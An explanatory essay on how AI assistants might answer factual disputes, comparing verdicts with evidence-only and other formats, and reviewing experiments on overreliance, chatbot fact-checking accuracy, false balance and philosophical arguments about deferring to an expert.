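# Giving a Verdict or Showing the Evidence: How AI Assistants Should Answer Factual Disputes

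## Factual disputes, the ways to answer them, and what is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, and many can search the web before they reply. People now ask them many of the questions they once typed into a search engine, including questions about factual disagreements. For example, two friends might disagree about a statistic, or someone might doubt a post that a relative shared, and one of them asks the assistant who is right.

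An assistant can answer a factual dispute with a verdict, with or without reasons. It can also show passages from sources without giving its own opinion, estimate the probability that the claim is true, argue both sides, or start by asking the user questions. The choice matters because assistants are sometimes wrong and people sometimes have to judge claims without one, so researchers have begun to compare these ways of answering in experiments.

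How AI assistants answer factual disputes could affect a great many people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who never open a chatbot still get AI answers. Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, at 42% of adults, while 20% use them for medical advice and 13% for news (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Pew's list does not include settling disputes, but *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka et al., 2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, mentions checking whether something one has read is true among the uses people report.

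### What counts as a factual dispute

A factual dispute is a disagreement over a claim that evidence can in principle show to be true or false. Textbooks on debate call such a claim a proposition of fact, as distinct from propositions of value, which judge worth or morality, and propositions of policy, which urge a course of action. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) applied this scheme to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Of these posts, 28.0% defended a proposition of fact, 44.7% a proposition of value and 27.3% a proposition of policy. Giving each post exactly one label makes the posts easy to count, but the results don't show how often a single argument contains all three types.

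Factual disputes also differ in the state of the evidence. Some are settled because strong evidence points one way, and others are open because good evidence conflicts or there is too little of it. Many disputes mix a factual question with a disagreement over values. Neighbours who argue about a proposed wind farm may disagree about how much electricity it would produce and about how much an unspoiled view is worth. An assistant can answer the first question from evidence, but on the second it can at most help them see that they disagree about values rather than facts.

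Sources disagree for several reasons, and not all of them make a question open. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) covers 458 queries, mostly with fresh Google results. Trained annotators worked out why the results for each query differed, if they did. In 161 cases there was no conflict, and the annotators' scheme calls for a direct answer with no alternative viewpoints. In 62 cases some of the sources were out of date. For example, pages on how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 or 38, depending on when they were written, and the right response is to give the latest figure. Another 115 queries had answers that differed but were compatible, such as whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city. Only five of the queries had results that conflicted because of misinformation.

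That leaves 115 queries under "conflicting opinions or research outcomes", where Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of the debate. This category is too broad for the present question because it mixes disputes that more trials could settle, such as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", with ones that no trial will settle, such as "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?"

The annotators of *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real claims for testing automated fact-checking, chose among four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last label covers claims that mislead without being strictly false, for example because someone has quoted only the convenient half of a passage.

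### One claim, six answers

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people saw an AI system's verdict on each of eight claims and could open two short evidence documents. One claim was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" and never generate the energy that went into building it.

The wording comes from a poster that circulated online and wrongly attributed it to Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian academic. Homer-Dixon explains in *No . . . I did not say wind energy is ‘Idiot Power’* that David Hughes wrote the text, which comes from a 2009 book Homer-Dixon co-edited, and that the poster leaves out the sentences that give the text its meaning. Hughes was asking how long a turbine must run to generate as much energy as went into it, and he answered three years or less on a good site and possibly never on a poor one. The sentence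 on the poster was his comment on the poor site.

Later estimates are more favorable to wind than Hughes's. Scientists consulted for Science Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy that is used* put the energy return of an average wind farm at about 20 times the input, and the payback time at three to six months out of a working life of about 25 years. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found in 2023 that most evidence points to a payback time of months rather than years. So the claim is false as a statement about windmills in general, and it belongs with the settled disputes. But the word "could" gives it a little truth. Full Fact's *Overblown* (2019), a British fact-check, rated the claim incorrect but accepted that it might in theory hold for badly placed turbines. Homer-Dixon considers that reading trivial, because nobody has a reason to build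 turbines in such places.

An assistant might answer the person who asks about the poster in any of these ways. The wording and the 2% figure are illustrative.

| Format | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | False. |
| Explained verdict | False. The poster cuts a longer passage short. A turbine on a good site repays its energy within three years, and only a badly placed one might never do so. |
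| Evidence-only answer | Hughes's passage with the missing sentences restored, and the payback estimates from Science Feedback, each with its source. No verdict and no commentary. |
| Probability | There is about a 2% chance that a typical working turbine never repays the energy spent on building it. |
| Both sides argued | For: a two-megawatt turbine takes 260 tonnes of steel, and with too little wind it may never repay the energy. Against: the average wind farm returns about 20 times what went into it. |
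| Question-first answer | Does the quotation look complete to you? What would you want to know about the place where the turbine stands? |

Even the shortest answer requires deciding what the claim means. "False" is correct for windmills in general, but a user who has the poor site in mind learns nothing from it and may think the assistant got it wrong. The explained verdict addresses this in one sentence. Arguing both sides of a settled claim carries the opposite risk, because two columns of similar length can suggest that the matter is evenly balanced.

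A useful probability refers to the claim itself, and the claim has to be precise enough to be true or false. In the version of the experiment without explanations, participants read that the system judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty". Warren and colleagues derived this score from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible labels, which here were true, false and not enough information. The most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least a third, so 31% cannot be the model's probability that the claim is false. A participant could reasonably misread the score as meaning that the claim has a 69% chance of being true.

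In practice, many assistants combine formats, giving an explained verdict with links underneath. The version of Althea that Churina and colleagues built to guide users falls between the evidence-only and question-first answers. It retrieves evidence and invites a provisional judgment after each step, but never gives a verdict. Debate formats also vary in strength. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a version at Google DeepMind in which people saw two complete AI analyses of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was not.

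### An explanation is not evidence

Here, evidence means material from outside the AI, such as a quoted passage, a table of data, or a document. An explanation is the AI's reasoning in its own words. An explanation may cite or even quote evidence, which makes the two look alike on the screen, but it can still badly misrepresent that evidence.

For example, the first evidence document for the windmill claim opens with a headline from PolitiFact, which had rated the poster's attribution to Homer-Dixon false in 2019. The headline begins "No, a professor didn't say" and then repeats the words of the claim. Warren and colleagues had the AI write one type of explanation that accounts for its certainty. In that explanation, the AI first correctly counts the headline as contradicting the claim, but then counts a fragment of the same headline, without the "No", as agreeing with it. A user who reads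 only the explanation would conclude that the document partly supports the poster, though anyone who opens the document can see that it doesn't.

Another claim in the experiment was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The AI wrongly called this true. Every quotation in its explanation was accurate, including several alarming figures, but the explanation omitted the words "Yes, but not all tea bags", which appear in the first evidence document and are enough to refute the claim.

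Many experiments blur this distinction by showing people a verdict and evidence together, as Churina and colleagues did in their Summary condition. If participants do better in such a condition, we cannot tell whether the verdict, the reasoning or the sources helped. Jain and colleagues separated these parts more than most. Their assistant produced search results, verbatim quotations, reasoning, judgments and a confidence score, and they showed different subsets to different groups. Even so, their evidence condition always included the search results, and no group saw the reasoning without the evidence.

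An evidence-only answer still depends on the AI to pick the passages, and a set chosen as one-sidedly as the poster's quotation would mislead even without commentary. Jain and colleagues warned their participants that the quotations, though really taken from the web pages, could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The user does gain evidence they can check without relying on the AI's account of it.

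### What the experiments measure

The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of claims that people judge correctly after seeing the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that some studies test only whether a person does better with the AI than alone. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish overreliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring the answer when it is right.

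In a hypothetical example, an AI judges 100 claims, each plainly true or false, and is right about 80 of them. Two groups of users see its answers, each group in a different format.

| Claims the user judges correctly | AI right (80 claims) | AI wrong (20 claims) | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Format B | 66 | 14 | 80 |

Overall accuracy is the same with both formats. People with Format A accept 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 80%, and reject 4 of its 80 correct answers, or 5%. People with Format B accept 6 of the wrong answers, or 30%, but reject 14 of the correct ones, or 17.5%.

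Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of claims on which the AI is right, *a* is users' accuracy on those claims, and *b* is their accuracy on the rest, then overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If users keep the same habits while the AI improves to being right 95% of the time, Format A gives about 91% accuracy and Format B about 82%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, Format A falls to 65% and Format B to about 78%. A single accuracy figure from an experiment therefore applies to one value of *p*, often one that the researchers chose when they picked the claims. Warren and colleagues, for instance, made their AI wrong on half of the claims, which is a sensible way to study errors but does not represent ordinary use well.

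Overreliance is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because a person who accepts a wrong answer might have reached the same answer alone. In Jain and colleagues' task, people checked sentences written by an AI. Among the low-confidence sentences that the AI had got wrong, people working without assistance judged only 61.5% correctly. Jain and colleagues therefore count overreliance as a drop in accuracy below that unaided level.

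Another remedy is to ask people for an answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and counts only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. People who drop a correct answer for wrong advice have overrelied on the AI, while those who keep a wrong answer despite correct advice have relied too much on themselves. This measure is cleaner, but Jain and colleagues note from earlier research that committing to an answer first can itself reduce overreliance, so the method may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. It also differs from ordinary use, since few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

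Trust and agreement are weaker measures of how well people judge an AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled way of measuring good reliance. They insist that trust is an attitude, that reliance is a behaviour, and that neither shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who agrees with everything an accurate AI says will score well on both agreement and accuracy without having judged anything.

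Studies of misinformation usually measure discernment, which is the average rating a person gives to true claims minus the average rating they give to false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people are rather good at telling true news from false. They also found a smaller tendency towards doubt, with people better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

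That lean is one reason why belief change alone does not measure accuracy. Suppose people rate how likely claims are to be true, from 0 to 100, and their ratings average 70 for true claims and 40 for false ones. After they talk to an assistant, the averages fall to 50 and 20. A study that asked only about false claims would count this as a success, because belief in them has halved. But discernment, the gap between the two averages, is still 30 points, and people have become more suspicious of true and false claims alike. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists borrowed from research on perception, distinguishes between the ability to tell true claims from false ones and a general readiness to call claims true or false.

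Belief change also has a simpler flaw as a measure: it shows that an answer persuaded people, but people can be persuaded of false claims as well as true ones. The explanation that moves someone away from the windmill poster is similar to one that would move them towards the false claim about tea bags. When a question is open, a large shift in either direction may be a mistake, because the evidence did not justify it.

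People are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, they should be right on about 80% of the claims they judge with 80% confidence. The same test applies to an assistant that states probabilities. Researchers often use the Brier score for this, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Warren and colleagues instead collected ratings from "not at all" to "extremely" confident. Such ratings can show that one group feels surer than another, but not whether either group is overconfident, because no particular success rate corresponds to a 6 out of 7.

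All of these measures can be taken while people still have the answer in front of them. In an unaided test, people judge claims without the assistant. Churina and colleagues, in an experiment with 961 participants, tested people again after ten days on some claims from the first session and some that nobody had seen. Repeated claims can be used to test whether a particular correction stuck, though imperfectly, because hearing a claim again makes it seem truer whether or not it is. New claims can be used to test whether any skill carried over. Someone who remembers ten days later that wind turbines make back the energy used to build them has retained a correction. To show that a skill carried over, they would have to see a different poster with another quotation cut short and think to look for the missing words.

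## The case for giving a verdict

Users of the social network X can tag its AI assistant, Grok, beneath any post and ask it a question. In Grok's first six months on X, the message it received most often was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. People who write that want a verdict, and the most direct argument for giving them one is that the assistant is more likely to be right than they are. Defenders of verdicts also argue that it makes sense for people to follow a judge they know is better, that withholding a verdict on a settled question misleads people about the evidence, and that checking everything themselves takes too long.

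### How often assistants are right

The most useful test compares an assistant with the kind of people who consult it. In a study by Jain and colleagues at DeepMind, the AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while unaided people judged 75.1% correctly at first and 82.7% with practice. But the sentences came from Gemini's replies to users, and most were probably not about things people dispute.

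Posts on X are closer to real disputes. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, compared professional fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts with those of two bots on X, Grok and its rival Perplexity. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A September 2026 version of the study has a larger sample of 188 posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that on these posts the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed among themselves 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 therefore agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would, though this doesn't show how often Grok-3 was right.

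Wack and Warren looked at requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and gave 600 of them to a Perplexity model to check Grok's verdicts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two AI systems may read the same web pages and make the same mistakes. Grok gave a mixed verdict on about a fifth of the posts it answered questions about.

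Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a verdict. This supports the case for verdicts, because other fact-checking rarely confirms that a claim is true. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional organisations were "true". Community Notes, the system through which X users write corrections to posts, never displays a note that says a post is accurate. Someone who wrongly doubts a true post therefore has few sources that will correct them. Pfänder and Altay found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news, which suggests that this mistake is common.

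Chatbots have also done fairly well in tests on false news stories. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. In July, they asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed completely less often than search engines, which were counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. An earlier audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Every story in these tests was false,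 so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) checked the individual statements in AI models' answers to 3,135 questions about politics and current events. The models were those current in May 2026.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% |
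| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% |

The two columns differ so much because an answer contained between 11 and 19 checkable claims on average, and one error is enough to make the whole answer count as flawed. Neither column measures the accuracy of a verdict, since most claims in an answer are undisputed background. Wilde and colleagues also used an AI judge that runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so the model with the best score partly graded its own answers. Human experts would have been imperfect judges too. When they judged whether claims were true, their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, mostly because they differed over how strictly to read the claims.

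DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated, and the models predicted the ratings poorly. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so a model that picks a label next to PolitiFact's is marked wrong even though a user would learn roughly the right thing. Still, web search helped less than one might expect, given that PolitiFact's articles are online.

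Assistants do especially badly on some kinds of question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated rules as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Assistants do worse on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and inconsistent answers in June 2025, and RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes similar problems in March 2026. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content circulating online, several models gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published its own checks.

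An AI assistant probably knows better than the ordinary user in most well-documented disputes, but that is doubtful when the dispute is about a video that appeared an hour ago. The user also has little evidence about the video, but can wait for more.

### Letting a better judge replace your own reasons

If an assistant is more reliable than you on some range of questions, how much should its verdict count? The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a demanding answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he was writing about authorities that tell people what to do, such as governments. One of his examples is an arbitrator to whom two people take a dispute. The arbitrator is supposed to decide based on the reasons that apply to the case. Because the decision already reflects those reasons, the two people should let it replace them instead of weighing it alongside them. Raz called this pre-emption.

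On Raz's view, you should treat an authority this way if you are likely to do better by following it than by trying to act on the reasons yourself. He uses error rates to argue that the authority's view should replace your reasons, not just be added to them. Suppose you form your own view, give the authority's some extra weight, and still overrule it whenever you feel strongly enough. You then make mistakes at the authority's rate when you follow it and at your own higher rate when you overrule it. Overruling it less would improve your record, and never overruling it would make your record as good as the authority's. The argument assumes that you have no other information, and in particular that you aren't more likely to feel strongly when the authority is wrong.

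In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. She argued that if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what another person believes than by working it out yourself, that person's belief gives you a reason that replaces your own reasons on the question. In the case of the windmill poster, a user may feel that the tonnes of steel in a turbine must count for something. But an estimate of the energy payback time already includes the steel, so a user who discounts the estimate because of the steel counts it twice. Raz and Zagzebski had human authorities in mind, but the argument from error rates depends only on reliability, so defenders of verdicts can apply it to an AI.

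Many philosophers think this goes too far. They hold that a rational person weighs the expert's opinion together with all the other available reasons, even if it is by far the strongest. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a trusted religious leader who declares something monstrous. If the leader's word has replaced a follower's own reasons, the follower has no grounds for rejecting it. Lackey would rather we treat experts as advisers and assess their arguments. An assistant's mistakes are usually more ordinary, but the same worry applies when it confidently gives the wrong score for a match the user attended.

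Defenders of pre-emption reply that the expert's verdict replaces only your reasons about the claim itself. You keep your reasons for thinking that the speaker is an expert, and a monstrous or absurd statement counts against those. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, in *Epistemic authority* (2020), explain why your reasons about the claim lose their force. Learning that someone better placed has reached a different conclusion gives you grounds to think that you misjudged what your evidence supports, and if you did, it makes little sense to keep relying on those reasons.

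The reply works well for someone with no special knowledge of the subject. It works less well for the person at the match, who has evidence that the assistant never weighed and can consider it without counting anything twice. Users also need their existing beliefs about the subject to notice that an answer is absurd, so their own reasons can't have disappeared completely. A more modest rule avoids both problems. Under it, users don't reweigh evidence that a better judge has already weighed, but they speak up if they have something new. This is easy with an assistant, because the user can type in the missing fact and ask again.

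### How a novice can choose an expert

All of this assumes that you can tell who the better judge is. Alvin Goldman explained why this is difficult in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). When two experts contradict each other, a novice lacks the knowledge to tell which of them is right. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people say about the two experts' competence, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

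An expert's track record is the most promising evidence for a novice. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Arguments help the novice less, although Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the details may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. This is weak evidence with chatbots, which produce fluent answers to objections whether or not the answers are right. Agreement can also be weak evidence. Goldman pointed out that a guru's opinion becomes no more credible because a thousand followers repeat it, and agreement among several assistants is similarly weak evidence if they have all read the same article.

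Many people on X are now in the position of Goldman's novice. *@Grok Is This True?* found that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. This partisan split doesn't look like the result of people comparing track records, though they may prefer an assistant for many reasons.

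People's stated trust also does not reliably predict whom they follow. In *Fact Checking Chatbot*, Lim (2024) showed 527 Singapore residents headlines labeled only "TRUE" or "FALSE" and varied who had supposedly checked them. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Participants who reported high trust in the government tended to follow the tool less when it was attributed to the government, and they judged the headlines less accurately.

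This weakens the case for a bare verdict more than the case for verdicts in general. A novice who is told only "false" can judge the answer only by the assistant's reputation. With a named source, the novice can at least ask who else agrees and what their interests are, but Wack and Warren found a link or a named source in only 30.4% of Grok's answers. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The best evidence about an assistant's record comes from tests like those described above, which hardly any users will have read. An assistant could help by telling users how often it has been right about similar questions.

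### What happens when nobody says which side is right

An assistant that withholds its verdict on a settled question can give a false impression, even though it may seem neutral. Journalists call this false balance, which means giving two sides similar space when the evidence strongly favours one.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested how comments from both sides of an issue affect people's view of expert agreement. Participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Although the count already showed how far the experts agreed, people who read the comments saw less agreement in general and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and those without one. They were also less likely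 to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found a similar effect on a question where it could do harm. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism–vaccine controversy on vaccine safety perceptions and behavioral intentions* (2013), they randomly assigned 320 students to read news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism, or an unrelated article. Students who read claims for and against the link were less certain that vaccines are safe, and less inclined to vaccinate their future children, than those who read only the claims against it.

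These experiments used quotations and news articles, so they apply most directly to assistants that argue both sides. An evidence-only answer also risks false balance if it shows one source for each side, as a cautious designer might choose to do. If all the passages support the same side, the answer avoids false balance, but the assistant has more or less given a verdict by choosing them. Megan Imundo and David Rapp, in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), found that a statement about where the weight of the evidence lies reduced the damage done by a balanced debate on climate change. As a middle course, an assistant could present both sides under such a statement, which is itself close to a verdict.

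An answer that contains the right information can still mislead if the verdict comes too late. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point* and began giving details. *Le Point* had never published the story, and Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which NPR quotes, call for "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Defenders of verdicts want roughly the same on settled questions. Their argument doesn't apply to open questions, where a confident verdict misrepresents the evidence just as badly.

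### The time a verdict saves

Someone who meets ten doubtful claims in an evening won't investigate all of them. In the DeepMind experiments, people who had search results and quotations checked about 15 sentences an hour. Chenglei Si and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found that people checked claims faster by reading an AI's explanation than by reading retrieved passages, with similar accuracy overall.

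Speed also matters on social media because most people see a post within hours of its appearance. Wack and Warren found that Grok typically replied 59 seconds after a request. Only 3.3% of the posts users asked about ever displayed a Community Note, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field trial in which an AI system wrote 1,614 notes for X, suggests that quick verdicts need not be crude. Raters who had seen all the notes on a post found the AI's notes more helpful than the human ones, though helpfulness depends only partly on accuracy.

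### When deferring beats judging

Whether to accept a verdict or look at the evidence yourself depends on *p*, the share of claims on which the AI is right, and on users' accuracy when it is right (*R*) and when it is wrong (*W*). Someone who always adopts the AI's verdict is right with probability *p*. For someone who judges from the evidence, the formula used earlier to compare Formats A and B gives an accuracy of *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Deferring is better when

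*p* > *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*

Moving the terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(1 − *R* + *W*) > *W*, and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + 1 − *R*)

The threshold is high when users are good at catching the AI's errors without rejecting its correct answers, and low when they reject its answers more or less at random. In his argument, Raz assumed that people cannot tell when the authority is wrong, and *R* and *W* measure how far that is true.

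In DeepMind's experiment, the group that saw search results and quotations, but no verdict, judged 79.3% of claims correctly when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. With *R* = 0.793 and *W* = 0.640, the threshold is 0.640 / 0.847, or about 76%. For people with no help, the rates were 71.3% and 61.5% and the threshold is about 68%, so good evidence makes deference harder to justify.

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy if the user always defers | Accuracy if the user judges from the evidence |
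|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| 76% | 76% | about 76% |
| 87.7% | 87.7% | 77.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 78.5% |

Only the top row reports an observed result. Jain and colleagues took *R* and *W* from 280 claims on which the AI had low confidence. It was right about 60.5% of them, so people did much better by judging for themselves. The 87.7% in the third row is the AI's accuracy on the whole set, and the 77.4% beside it assumes that people would do no better on easy claims than on hard ones, though they almost certainly would. If *R* rose to 0.90 while *W* stayed the same, the threshold would be 86%, and with *R* at 0.95 it would be 93%. The 76% figure is best read as a worked example for one group of people and one set of difficult sentences. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad and applies to one user at a time, so it leaves out the harm when many people adopt the same wrong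 answer.

People who receive a verdict rarely defer to it completely. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people judged anything from skin lesions to news headlines, with an AI that was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it wrongly contradicted them. Always switching would have been correct in 62% of disagreements, while people's actual choices were correct in about 52%. On average, people gave the AI's answers too little weight, so a verdict helped them less than its accuracy would suggest.

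Berger and colleagues got better results by keeping the judgments separate. A person and an AI each decide alone, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. This beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets. The procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, and two friends who disagree about a fact have already cast two of the votes. If the friends are equally reliable and all three votes are independent, the friends' votes cancel out, and the AI's verdict is worth following whenever it is right more than half the time on claims of that kind, a far lower threshold than 76%. The AI's vote is independent only if the friend who types the question doesn't reveal which answer is their own.

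## The case for showing the evidence

The assistant could show the two friends the passages that bear on their disagreement and let them decide, instead of giving its own verdict. They would then have a chance of catching its mistakes, as people who opened the first document on the tea-bag claim did.

Evidence also remains useful if the verdict turns out to be wrong. If an assistant says that 35 countries recognise same-sex marriage and shows the dated page the figure came from, the reader can tell that the figure may be old and knows where to look for a newer one. A reader who remembers only the figure can just keep it or drop it.

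When an assistant shows the evidence, two friends who disagree can judge it themselves, and neither has to trust the other's choice of assistant. A friend who uses Perplexity has little reason to accept "Grok says so", but can read the passage Grok cites and may come to the same conclusion.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The fullest version of this idea is "evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision is best, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the points for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred,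 only three chose Bluster.

Most AI tools nevertheless work like Bluster. An explained verdict gives reasons for the AI's answer and against the others, so a user who disagrees gets no help testing their own view. Miller's alternative gives the evidence for and against each option the user wants to consider. For example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions sets aside the unlikely diagnoses, narrowing seven to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itchiness and a recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can examine the other two diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

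Showing the evidence against an option matters because people tend to stop looking once they have an answer they like. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. People in a dispute have already settled on an idea, so an assistant might help each of them most by showing the evidence against their side.

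Evaluative AI needs some changes before it fits factual disputes. Cutting seven diagnoses to three still leaves the doctor a choice, but a disputed claim often has only two options, true and false. If the assistant drops the unlikely one, it has given a verdict, and if it keeps both on a settled question, it risks false balance. The proposal therefore suits open questions better than settled ones.

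A tool can reduce the risk of false balance by showing how strong each piece of evidence is. The weight of evidence that a finding *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ]

The fraction is how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A finding that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero, and one that is more likely if the hypothesis is false has a negative weight. The weights of independent findings add up, but articles that copy one another should count only once.

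In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a tool based on this measure and tested it in experiments. With the tool, people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than when they got a recommendation or only the AI's explanation, but underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations.

Miller recommends evaluative AI only for decisions that matter, come up rarely and leave time to think, which excludes most arguments between friends. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, takes a similar view and notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller also acknowledges this, and describes an experiment in which making people think before they saw the AI's recommendation somewhat reduced overreliance, but participants liked those versions least. The experiment is probably better evidence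 of what users will tolerate than a show of hands at a talk.

### The cost of checking

Whether people use evidence depends partly on how much work it takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out that someone who has an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. They argue that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, so overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. If so, showing support for an answer will reduce overreliance only when checking that support is much easier than doing the whole task.

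Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could spot the mistake. The researchers call the route an explanation, but it works more like evidence, because participants could check it against the maze.

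On small mazes, 10 squares by 10, showing the route did not change overreliance. The researchers had expected it to reduce overreliance on 25 by 25 mazes, but it did not. On 50 by 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. Further experiments varied how hard the route was to follow. For example, a list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more effort to check than a highlighted line. Overreliance fell further when checking was easier, and it also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

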